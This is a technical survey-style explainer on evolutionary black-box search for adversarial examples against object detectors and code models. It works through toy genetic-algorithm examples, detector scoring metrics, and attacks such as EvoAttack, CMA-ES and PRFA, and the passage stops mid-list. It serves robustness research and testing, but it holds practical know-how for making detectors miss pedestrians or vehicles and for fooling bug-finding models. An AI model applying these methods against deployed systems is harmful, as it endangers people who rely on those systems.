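# Evolutionary search for adversarial examples against object detectors and source-code models

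## Adversarial examples, detectors, code models and evolutionary search

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, either slightly or without changing its meaning, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a dog can make an image classifier label it "ostrich", and renaming one variable in a buggy program can make a bug-finding model mark it as safe.

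Evolutionary search is one way to find adversarial examples. The attacker keeps a set of altered candidates, runs the model on each, scores the outputs, and builds new candidates from the best-scoring ones. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Researchers have used it against image classifiers, object detectors (which locate and label the things in a picture), and models that read or write source code.

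### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early attacks to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. The name came later, from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a classifier *f*, an image *x* whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* such that

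*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* still between 0 and 1.

They found *r* using the model's gradients, which indicate whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the model's error. This worked on every network they studied, and the changes were hardly visible.

Random noise is far less effective at fooling a model than perturbations found by optimisation. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became almost unreadable to people, but the model labelled 51% of them correctly. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples therefore lie close to ordinary inputs but seem to fill little of the space around them, so an attacker has to search for them.

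"Slightly" needs a measure. For images, most work uses one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out together. Write δ for the perturbation, the altered image minus the original:

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
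- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none by more than the limit.

The three measures can differ a lot. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives 1 on each of them. Changing 10,000 greyscale pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 of 10,000, an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 0.01, and probably nobody would notice it. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. The figures here assume pixel values from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, the L2 and L-infinity figures are 255 times larger.

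Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the specific wrong output the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong output.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, as Szegedy and colleagues did. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of a cloud service. NIST uses "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. A query is one run of the attacked model (the victim model) on a candidate input, and black-box attackers usually measure their effort in queries.

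Some black-box attackers avoid most queries to the target model by preparing the perturbation on a surrogate, another model whose internals they can access, and then trying it on the target. This works because a perturbation that fools one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues found this for networks with different architectures or different training data.

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the model returns. In the score-based setting, the model returns its confidence along with its label. If confidence in "cat" drops from 0.80 to 0.71, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the label is still "cat". In the label-only setting, also called decision-based, the attacker sees "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Many label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting from an input that the model already misclassifies and moving it towards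 the original input while keeping the label wrong.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) states that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries per example, while NIST says that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Both figures come from work on classifiers and may not hold for detectors or code models.

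### What an object detector returns

An image classifier returns one set of class probabilities for the whole image, whereas an object detector returns a list of detections, which can be long or empty. Each detection has a box defined by four numbers, a class such as "dog", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Images in COCO, the photo dataset used in most detector research, contain seven labelled objects on average, and one training image contains 63.

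The network itself proposes many more boxes than there are objects. In the original design of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, the network divides the image into a grid of S × S cells and predicts B boxes in each cell, along with one set of probabilities for C classes. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the output has S × S × (B × 5 + C) numbers. With a 7 × 7 grid, two boxes per cell and 20 classes, that makes 1,470 numbers describing 98 boxes, for a picture that may contain two dogs. The confidence of a detection is a product:

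confidence = P(class, given that an object is there) × P(object) × IoU.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In training, the two boxes are the predicted box and the true one. At run time there is no true box, so the network estimates P(object) × IoU as a single number, the box score. Multiplying a box score of 0.8 by a class probability of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.72, which an attacker can lower by reducing either factor.

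*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes two filters that then shorten the list. The first drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold. The detector's user sets that threshold, which affects what an attack has to achieve. In *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024) treated an object as undetected when its confidence was 0.9 or lower. An attack that lowers a pedestrian's confidence from 0.97 to 0.85 succeeds by that rule but would fail if the threshold were 0.5.

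The other filter is non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose a detector places two 10 × 10 boxes on the same dog, one shifted two pixels to the right of the other, with confidences of 0.92 and 0.85. They share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the filter deletes the box at 0.85 and leaves one box on the dog.

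If an attacker lowers the score of the first box from 0.92 to 0.30, the threshold removes it. But nothing then suppresses the box at 0.85, so the detector still reports the dog, two pixels away. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, blame this replacement for the poor results of many earlier attacks on detectors.

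Some detectors don't need a duplicate filter. DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, predicts a fixed number of slots at once and labels the unused ones "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one slot, so there should be no duplicates to delete. Newer versions of YOLO also omit the filter, but Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still rely on it.

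### What code models do

A code model is a neural network, nowadays usually a language model, that takes source code as its input, its output or both. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, divide the common tasks into understanding code and generating text or code. These six tasks are typical:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | A function | Faulty or not faulty |
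| Clone detection | Two pieces of code | Whether they do the same thing |
| Authorship attribution | A program | The likely author, from a fixed list |
| Summarisation | A function | A sentence describing it |
| Translation | A program in one language | The same program in another language |
| Generation | A description or unfinished code | New code |

Defect detection, clone detection and authorship attribution are classification tasks. The model chooses from a short list of labels and often gives a confidence score, so attacking it is much like attacking an image classifier, except that the input is code. Many published attacks on code models target only these tasks. A high success rate against a defect detector does not show that a model that writes code would fail in the same way.

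For summarisation, translation and generation, the model outputs a sequence of words or code symbols. There is no fixed list of answers, and two different outputs may both be correct.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is the most common form of evolutionary search in this field. The following toy example shows each step of the attack in *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), with simpler arithmetic.

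Take an image of four grey pixels, (0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.50), and a classifier that knows two labels, "cat" and "dog". Its confidence in "cat" is

0.4 + pixel 1 − pixel 2 + pixel 3 − pixel 4,

which gives 0.80 for this image. The attacker does not know the formula and sees only the confidence. The goal is to bring it below 0.50 without changing any pixel by more than 0.10, which is an L-infinity limit.

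The attacker begins with a population, here four copies of the image, each changed randomly within the limit. One query per copy gives that copy's fitness, the number the attacker is trying to raise. Fitness here is 1 minus the confidence in "cat".

| Candidate | Changes to pixels 1 to 4 | Confidence in "cat" | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.08, +0.06, +0.04, −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 35% |
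| B | +0.02, −0.04, −0.09, +0.06 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 36% |
| C | +0.05, +0.01, −0.03, −0.06 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 16% |
| D | −0.01, −0.07, +0.08, +0.04 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 13% |

None of the four fools the classifier, and C and D are further from doing so than the original input. The algorithm next selects pairs of parents at random, with probability proportional to fitness, so A and B are likely choices and D is unlikely but possible. It also copies the best candidate, B, unchanged into the next generation, a step known as elitism, so that the search never loses its best result.

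Crossover then builds a child from two parents by taking each pixel from one or the other. Suppose the draw gives A and B, and the child takes pixels 1 and 2 from A and pixels 3 and 4 from B. Its changes are (−0.08, +0.06, −0.09, +0.06), and its fitness would be 0.49. The child combines A's useful changes in the first half of the image with B's in the second half.

Mutation adds a small random change to a few pixels. Suppose it adds 0.05 to pixel 2 of the child. The pixel's total change would then be +0.11, which is over the limit, so the algorithm clips it to +0.10. The classifier's confidence in "cat" is now 0.47, and it labels the image "dog". The adversarial example is (0.52, 0.50, 0.61, 0.56), with an L0 of 4, an L2 of about 0.17 and an L-infinity of 0.10.

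Crossover does not always help. A child of A and D that takes pixels 1 and 3 from D and the other two from A has a fitness of 0.17, well below A's. The next selection will probably eliminate such children. B's score is already known, so only the three new children need testing, which brings the total to seven queries plus one for the original image.

The toy example also shows why confidence scores help the search. If the model returns only labels, all four starting candidates are classified as "cat" and have the same fitness, so selection among them is random.

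Real searches run much longer. Against detectors, McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues used a population of 32 candidates for up to 400 generations, so the search could go through more than 12,000 candidates for a single image.

### Other evolutionary methods

Differential evolution also keeps a population, but it creates changes from the differences between members. To make a new candidate, it takes one member and adds a fraction of the difference between two others. For pixel 1 of the toy example, A plus half of (B − C) gives −0.08 + 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.095. It then mixes the candidate with an existing member, and the result replaces that member only if it scores at least as well. The steps shrink automatically as the members become more similar.

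In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate is a particle with a position and a velocity. In every round, the velocity shifts towards the best position the particle has found and the best the swarm has found. The same particles move throughout the search and produce no offspring.

Evolution strategies make new candidates by adding random noise, usually Gaussian, to one or a few parents, and keep only the best, often without crossover. They adjust the size of the noise as they go. Natural evolution strategies, a variant that NIST lists among the score-based methods, use the scores of all the samples to shift the centre of the noise, which amounts to a rough estimate of the gradient.

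CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts the shape of the noise. It tracks which changes tend to succeed together, such as raising pixel 2 while lowering pixel 1, and samples more in those directions. It stores this information in a matrix with about n²/2 distinct entries for n variables, so attacks on full-size images need a simplified version of the method or fewer variables.

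In their basic forms, these four methods work on lists of real numbers, which suits pixels. A genetic algorithm can also recombine non-numeric items, such as variable names.

### What changes outside image classification

A classifier's probabilities add up to one, so the toy search could lower the probability of "cat" until "dog" became the top class. A detector's boxes aren't linked by any such constraint. The detector outputs an unordered set of boxes whose length can change from one candidate to the next, but the search still needs to reduce it to a single number. NIST makes the related point that an attacker targeting a road-sign detector has to fool the model in several boxes of different sizes at once.

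Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, distinguish three goals for an attacker: removing a detection, changing its class, and adding an object that is not there. A fitness function that suits one goal may be useless for another. Their results also give a reason to look beyond the detector's bounding box. They searched for the smallest sets of pixels sufficient to produce a detection, and about 62% of those sets lay at least partly outside the box. In some of their images, changing only the pixels outside the box made the detection disappear.

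The search space is also very large. The digit images that Szegedy and colleagues attacked have 784 pixels each, and a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a usual input for a classifier, has 268,203 values. Liang and colleagues count more than two million values for their detectors. A population of a few dozen candidates samples very little of such a space, and much of the design of attacks on detectors often goes into choosing which pixels to leave unchanged.

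When a code model outputs a sequence, such as a summary, the attacker can't define success as a change of label. Instead, the attacker has to choose a distance measure and decide how far the new summary must be from the old one, or from a human-written reference, to count as wrong. The search then tries to maximize that distance. If the measure is poor, harmless rewordings will be counted as successes.

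The input changes as well. A pixel can move by 0.01, but a variable name cannot. Consider this function:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

Renaming `s` to `acc` everywhere leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but renaming it only in the last line makes the program stop with an error. Renaming `s` to `p` everywhere produces a program that runs without errors but returns twice the last price. Chen and colleagues note more generally that code must obey a strict grammar and still execute, and that even a small change can make it fail. NIST reports a similar problem in network security, where methods designed for continuous data produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

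The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms do not apply directly to programs. Renaming every variable in a file changes much of its text, but the result can still be a valid adversarial example because the program behaves the same way. Mutation has to choose from a list of permitted edits, and crossover needs its own check because two valid parents can produce an invalid child. If one parent renames `s` to `x` and the other renames `p` to `x`, a child that inherits both changes will have two variables named `x`.

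## Scoring an attack on an object detector

Attackers have to reduce a detector's list of boxes to a single number both during the search, to decide which candidates to keep, and afterwards, to report how much damage the attack did. Many papers use different scores for these two purposes, and they usually report the damage using mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure of a detector's accuracy.

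### From boxes to mean average precision

To grade a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with the correct ones, known as the ground truth, which people have usually drawn by hand. Liang and colleagues use the common rule. A detection is a true positive if its IoU with a ground-truth box is greater than 0.5 and the two have the same class. Each ground-truth box can match only one detection, so a second box on the same dog is a false positive, and so is any box with the wrong class or too little overlap. A real object that matches no detection is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

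precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold. A higher threshold removes false boxes but also misses real objects.

Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. The evaluator takes every detection of one class in the whole test set, sorts them from most to least confident, and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the form that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, use, it is the sum over all detections *i* of

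(*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) × *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are the precision and recall after the first *i* detections.

mAP is the average of AP over all classes. The COCO version also averages over ten IoU limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, while mAP50 uses only the limit of 0.50. The difference matters for boxes that are slightly out of place. A box with an IoU of 0.67, like that of the two overlapping boxes in the earlier dog example, is correct at four of the ten limits and wrong at the other six.

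Papers define mAP differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over IoU thresholds, whereas *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an average over classes. Two mAP figures are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

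COCO also gives separate values for small objects (an area under 32 × 32 pixels), large objects (over 96 × 96) and medium ones in between. An attack can lower these values by very different amounts. When Liang and colleagues attacked the DetectoRS detector, its overall mAP fell from 0.61 to 0.28. For small objects it fell from 0.39 to 0.09, a loss of 77%, but for large objects it fell only from 0.82 to 0.49, a loss of 40%. Cao and colleagues point out that in a driving scene, the largest person is usually the closest to the car and so the most dangerous one to miss.

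### One attack at several thresholds

Suppose a detector finds all three dogs in an image, with well-placed boxes and confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92. An attack lowers the confidences to 0.88, 0.60 and 0.85 without moving any box.

| Confidence threshold | Dogs found before | Dogs found after | Share of dogs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

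The same attack can count as a complete success at a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a complete failure at 0.5. Researchers use thresholds across this range and beyond. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues use 0.9. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) count detections above 0.25, which they describe as the default for YOLO-type detectors. For mAP, they follow the COCO procedure and keep every box with a confidence of at least 0.001.

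The mAP would not change either if these three dogs were the entire test set. AP would be 1 before and after the attack, because the sorted list would still contain only correct boxes. In a larger test set, the same attack could lower mAP, but only because false boxes from other images would move ahead of these dogs in the list. For the same altered image, one paper could therefore report that every object vanished and another could report no loss of accuracy.

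Now suppose the attack also produces three false "dog" boxes, with confidences of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.55. The sorted list becomes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.88 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | No | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.55 | No | 0.50 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, precision has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Recall is still 1, because the detector still finds every dog. Recall goes up by a third at each correct box, so AP is (0.50 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.59. (Many evaluation programs first smooth the curve, which would give 0.64.)

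AP depends more on where the false boxes rank by confidence than on how many there are. If their confidences were 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53, they would lower precision at the 0.5 threshold just as much, but AP would stay at 1 because the boxes for all three dogs would rank above them.

The stricter criterion, which McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues use to stop their search, requires that the detector find nothing above 0.9. The false box at 0.93 therefore makes the attack fail, even though all three real dogs score below the threshold.

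### Scores that guide the search

mAP is a poor guide for a search. It describes a whole test set, while the attacker is usually working on one image, and Kang and Baek treat it as undefined for a single image. A yes-or-no criterion such as "nothing above 0.9" is worse still, since it scores all failed candidates alike, as bare labels did in the toy example. The search needs a score that moves whenever a confidence moves.

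One such score is the mean confidence over the objects in the original image, which McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues use as one part of their fitness. In the three-dog example, the candidate lowers it from 0.95 to 0.78. But a lower mean does not always bring the search closer to success. A second candidate might leave the dogs at 0.10, 0.95 and 0.92. The search would rank it higher because its mean is 0.66, but at a threshold of 0.9 the detector still finds two dogs, whereas it finds none with the first candidate. At a threshold of 0.5 the ranking would be right, because only the second candidate hides a dog.

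Liang and colleagues use class margins instead. The margin of a box is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the box's own class. A box with 0.80 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat" has a margin of −0.65. If the attack changes these to 0.45 and 0.50, the margin is +0.05 and the label flips. Liang and colleagues add up the margins of all the boxes, treating correct and false boxes differently. A sum has the same weakness as a mean. Once a box's label is wrong, raising its margin from 0.1 to 0.6 doesn't make the attack more successful, but it improves the total as much as an equal increase on a box that still has the correct label.

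Neither score covers all of the detector's output. For instance, mean confidence over the original objects does not change when the attack creates false boxes elsewhere.

### Which measure changes for which failure

An attacker may want the detector to miss objects, report objects that aren't there, label objects wrongly or put boxes in the wrong place. These failures affect precision and recall differently. The table counts all classes together.

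| Failure | Recall | Precision | Other measures that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished object | Falls | Unchanged if there are no false boxes | Mean confidence; number of detections |
| Invented object | Unchanged | Falls | False positives per image; number of detections |
| Wrong label | Falls | Falls | Share of objects with the attacker's chosen label |
| Misplaced box | Falls if IoU drops below the limit | Falls if IoU drops below the limit | mAP at stricter IoU limits |

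A wrong label counts twice, as a missed object and as a false box. If the detector labels one of the three dogs a cat, precision and recall both drop to 2/3. A badly misplaced box has the same effect.

mAP can fall in all four cases, so a low mAP does not reveal what went wrong. Yahn and colleagues tested one version of their gradient-based attack that makes objects vanish and another that invents them. On a detector called AlignDETR, the first lowered mAP from 51.4 to 1.6 and the second lowered it to 1.4 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The two figures are nearly the same, but a car that sees no pedestrians and a car that sees dozens of imaginary ones would behave very differently.

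Error counts separate missed objects from false alarms. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which deals with radar images, reports the false-negative rate (1 minus recall) and the number of false positives per image alongside mAP. Its attack made the detector miss 41% of objects and add about one false alarm per image. Nguyen and colleagues instead list a false-positive rate, which divides false positives by all cases with no object to find. That works for a classifier, but an image has no definite number of places where an object is absent, so a count per image is easier to interpret.

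The *TIDE* toolbox (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) breaks a detector's errors down more finely, into six types. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists these as wrong class, poor location, both together, duplicates, detections on background, and missed objects.

A success rate that counts only wrong labels can mislead, because the detector may also give the same object a correctly labeled box. Nguyen and colleagues describe the duplicate filter as working within one class at a time, so it can keep both a "dog" box and a "cat" box on the same animal. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found this in backdoor attacks, where the attacker tampers with training so that a visible trigger later causes a chosen mistake. With an earlier attack on the detector FCOS, 99% of the objects carrying the trigger got the attacker's label, but the detector still found 76% of them under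 their true label. Dunnett and colleagues therefore report both rates. Reporting both also makes sense for adversarial examples, since the filter treats their boxes in the same way.

Counting the detections that remain after an attack can also mislead. Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO, a detector built from a spiking neural network, whose units pass on-off pulses to each other. They used gradients to minimise the sum of all confidences, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The detector's mAP50 fell by 92%, from 0.528 to 0.042, but the number of detections fell by only 29%. Most of the remaining boxes were wrong. Under the same attack, a conventional detector, YOLOv3-tiny, lost 96% of its mAP50 and nearly all its detections.

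This effect may be rare. The other three spiking detectors lost most of their boxes, as conventional detectors do, and a stronger optimiser also removed 89% of EMS-YOLO's detections. But a safety monitor that only counts boxes could have missed the weaker attack.

### When a neighbouring box takes over

In the earlier example of a dog with boxes scored 0.92 and 0.85, the detector reported the 0.85 box once the attacker had pushed the 0.92 box below the threshold.

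During a search, weakening a box can therefore suddenly stop lowering the reported confidence. As the first box falls from 0.92, the confidence reported for the dog falls with it, but only to 0.85. After that, the neighbouring box is the strongest, and lowering the first one to 0.60 or 0.10 does not change the reported confidence. A perturbation may weaken both boxes, since they cover much the same pixels, but an attacker who sees only the filtered list cannot tell how many other overlapping boxes the filter removed.

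Whether the replacement box counts as a success for the attack depends on its position. Suppose the dog fills a 10 × 10 pixel square. The detector's best box is one pixel too far to the right, and a weaker box is four pixels too far. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.54, so a filter with a limit of 0.5 deletes the weaker one. If the attack removes the best box, the weaker one appears in the output. Its IoU with the dog is 0.43, so the evaluator records one missed dog and one false positive, and mAP falls even though the output still contains a box labelled "dog" that covers 60% of the animal.

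Cao and colleagues found this with adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one area of the image. In some of their examples, mAP dropped to nearly zero although the detector had not completely missed anyone. Some people had one poorly fitting box and others had several fragments, so a car would probably still brake for them.

The attack scores location and confidence together. It takes the ten most confident "person" boxes, multiplies each one's confidence by its IoU with the largest person in the image, and minimises the highest product. If the attack has lowered the best box in the dog example to 0.30 and the weaker one is at 0.85, the products are 0.30 × 0.82 = 0.25 and 0.85 × 0.43 = 0.37. The weaker box now has the higher product, so the attack targets it next, even though it fits the dog less closely. Minimising IoU alone did not work on a single image, because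 IoU settled at about 0.6 and the confidence stayed high enough for detection.

This approach needs the unfiltered boxes, which Cao and colleagues get from a surrogate model. Liang and colleagues use a different score that also rewards false boxes, which they expect to block the replacements.

### Defining a successful attack

The success rate of an attack on a classifier is usually the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies (*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, 2025). For a detector, authors must also decide whether to count objects or images, whether one lost object is enough for success, and how much overlap still counts as a detection. Nguyen and colleagues mention one evaluation in which an image counted as a success only if no boxes were left in it. Other authors report the share of images that still contain any detection above a threshold, or the average number of such detections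 per image.

An attack's score also depends on the reference used to measure it. Cao and colleagues note that attack papers treat the detector's output on the clean image as the ground truth. Suppose an image has ten people, and the detector finds eight before the attack and four after it. The attack has hidden 50% of the people the detector had found. Measured against human labels, the detector now misses 60% of the people, but that includes two it had missed before the attack.

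Cao and colleagues propose a measure called the practical attack success rate. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The first condition is much stricter than the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, but the second is more lenient than counting every object, so the new rate can be lower or higher than the ordinary one. For one existing method, a patch prepared on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3 scored 52% on the ordinary measure and 36% on the new one. A patch prepared on YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv4 scored 30% and 35%. In crowds, a box around one pedestrian can overlap a hidden neighbour, so a real detector failure counts as a failed attack.

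Other recent work keeps mAP and adds measures for specific goals. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found mAP and average recall too limited for comparing attacks that hide, create or alter products, so it added separate rates for hiding and altering. It also checks whether the boxes have a plausible shape and position, since an unrealistically small box could trigger an anomaly detector. *ARMOR* (2026), which covers defenses for detectors of cars in aerial images, uses mean confidence over all real objects as its main measure because the attacker aims to hide the car. It adds AP where false positives matter.

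There is still no common standard for scoring these attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that studies differ in their detectors, datasets, measures, target classes and query limits, which makes published results hard to compare. Two benchmarks from 2025 standardise some of these choices. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares patch defences by AP and attack success rate. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) runs the same attacks on many detectors, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and up to 20 steps, and reports each detector's mAP under attack. Those attacks use gradients, so the results are limited evidence of how detectors would perform against an attacker who sees only their output.

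## Evolutionary search against object detectors

The evolutionary attacks EvoAttack and GARSDC treat a detector's false boxes in opposite ways. EvoAttack searches for an image in which the detector finds nothing, so it scores a candidate as worse if a new false box appears. GARSDC tries to remove correct boxes and strengthen false ones, so a confident false box improves a candidate's score. Because images are large, both attacks change only part of the image at a time.

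### EvoAttack

*Evoattack* (Chan and Cheng, 2025) describes a genetic algorithm that needs no surrogate model or knowledge of the detector's internals. The settings and results below come from their first version of the attack, published in 2022.

Each candidate is a complete copy of the image with some noise added, and the population has 16 candidates. EvoAttack runs the detector on each one and adds up the confidences of everything the detector reports:

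fitness = sum of the confidences of all detected objects.

Here a lower value is better. The detector reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.7, so an object adds nothing to the sum once its confidence drops below that.

Suppose the detector finds a skier with confidence 0.95 and a backpack with confidence 0.75, for a sum of 1.70. One candidate lowers them to 0.80 and 0.74, for a sum of 1.54. Another lowers them to 0.94 and 0.69, but its sum is only 0.94 because the backpack is no longer detected. EvoAttack ranks the second candidate higher, although its confidences fell by a total of only 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the first. A plain mean over the original objects would give no extra reward for crossing the threshold.

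Crossover happens with probability 0.6. It cuts two parents at a point and joins the pieces, so patches of noise that already work tend to stay together.

Mutation changes only pixels inside the boxes that the detector reported in the previous generation. If a 640 × 500 pixel image contains one object with a 160 × 200 box, this rule excludes 90% of the pixels. Once the detector stops reporting an object, EvoAttack stops adding noise there. If the detector reports a neighbouring box instead, as in the earlier dog example, EvoAttack adds the next round of noise to that box.

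The rule may also exclude useful pixels, since Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that pixels outside the box often matter too.

For each pixel it picks, EvoAttack adds a random amount between 0.025 and 0.05 to all three colour values. The number of pixels it picks per object, *n*, depends on the generation *g*:

*n* = max(*g*/α, 1) as long as *g* ≤ β

*n* = *N* × *P* × *g*/β once *g* > β

*N* is the number of pixels in the object's box, *P* is a basic mutation rate, and α and β are settings that Chan and Cheng chose by trial. With α = 15, β = 750, *P* = 0.01 and the 160 × 200 box, which has 32,000 pixels, EvoAttack starts by changing one pixel per generation and reaches 50 at generation 750. The second formula then applies, and the number jumps to 320 and rises to 853 by generation 2,000.

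A fixed rate of 1% would change 320 pixels in every generation. Over 300 generations, that is 96,000 pixel changes along one line of descent, compared with about 3,000 under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule therefore adds little noise to an image that is easy to attack, but still adds enough to a difficult one for the search to finish.

The search stops when the detector finds nothing in one of the candidates. If that hasn't happened after 2,000 generations, the attack has failed. With 16 candidates per generation, the search can use up to 32,000 queries per image. Chan and Cheng designed EvoAttack for testing detectors before deployment, so they judged it by the size of the perturbation, not by speed.

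The first test used 30 random COCO images and RetinaNet, a common convolutional detector. On average, the adaptive rule changed 31% fewer pixels than a fixed rate and reduced the L2 norm by 21%. It changed fewer pixels in 26 of the 30 images, but the L2 norm was smaller in only 19. Most of the benefit came from 20 easy images, which EvoAttack solved before generation β. On those, the adaptive rule changed 82% fewer pixels and reduced the L2 norm by 65%.

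On the same 30 images, EvoAttack also removed every detection by Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes regions and then classifies them. This took almost twice as many changed pixels and twice the L2 norm, and only six images were easy. Chan and Cheng conclude that this Faster R-CNN is more robust than RetinaNet. They also used 30 images to attack a RetinaNet trained on street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, and made it miss vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The 2025 version adds the detector YOLOv5 and data from aerial vehicles.

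Thirty images per detector is a small sample, although repeated runs gave similar results. The comparison with random search is also weaker than it looks, because Chan and Cheng's random search had no population, crossover or restriction to the boxes. It changed far more pixels than EvoAttack did, and more than the boxes contained, but the lack of restriction alone could explain much of the difference. A random search limited to the same boxes would have shown how much the evolutionary part adds.

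McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues later used EvoAttack as their baseline for attacks on Faster R-CNN and DETR. Using a fitness function that combines several measures, they report about 60% less noise on average than EvoAttack.

### Attacking with less information or fewer variables

EvoAttack needs confidence scores, which some systems do not return. The Evaporate Attack (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2020, *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors*) uses only the positions and labels of the boxes. These still give an attacker more information than a classifier's single label, because a box can move or shrink, or one of several boxes can vanish, before the attack fully succeeds.

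Wang and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful only if the detector missed every object in it. By that rule, the attack succeeded on 84% of images with YOLOv3 and 48% with Faster R-CNN.

*A CMA-ES-Based Adversarial Attack Against Black-Box Object Detectors* (2021) adds noise only inside the object's box and reduces the number of variables before the search begins. Without that reduction, an object in a 160 × 200 pixel box would have 96,000 variables, one for each colour value, and the matrix that basic CMA-ES keeps would need about 4.6 billion entries.

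The attack hid one chosen object in 86% of cases, with an average of 5,124 queries. Hiding all objects worked in 74% of cases and took an average of 6,154 queries, so it needed only about 20% more queries but failed almost twice as often. These success rates are not comparable with the mAP figures reported for the next two attacks, but the query counts can be roughly compared. Both averages are above the 4,000 queries that PRFA and GARSDC allow per image.

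### Square Attack and PRFA

The main baselines for GARSDC are two random-search attacks. One of them, Square Attack, was designed for image classifiers and keeps a single altered image. In each step it picks a square at a random position, changes the noise inside it, runs the model, and keeps the change only if the score improves. This is close to the simplest evolution strategy, which has one parent and one child.

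Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted Square Attack to detectors in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* and then built their own attack, PRFA, on top of it. They describe PRFA as the first query-based black-box attack on detectors, although the Evaporate Attack appeared in 2020 and the CMA-ES attack in 2021.

PRFA's score compares each predicted box with the real objects of the same class. What the box adds to the total depends on its confidence:

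- at 0.90 or above, its IoU with the real object;
- below 0.90, a constant times the difference between the score of its class and the highest score of any other class.

The search minimises the total. While the detector's confidence in a box is very high, PRFA aims to push the box off the object. Once the confidence has fallen, PRFA aims to change the label.

It also changes how Square Attack picks and fills its squares:

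- It searches only in areas where the detector has found objects.
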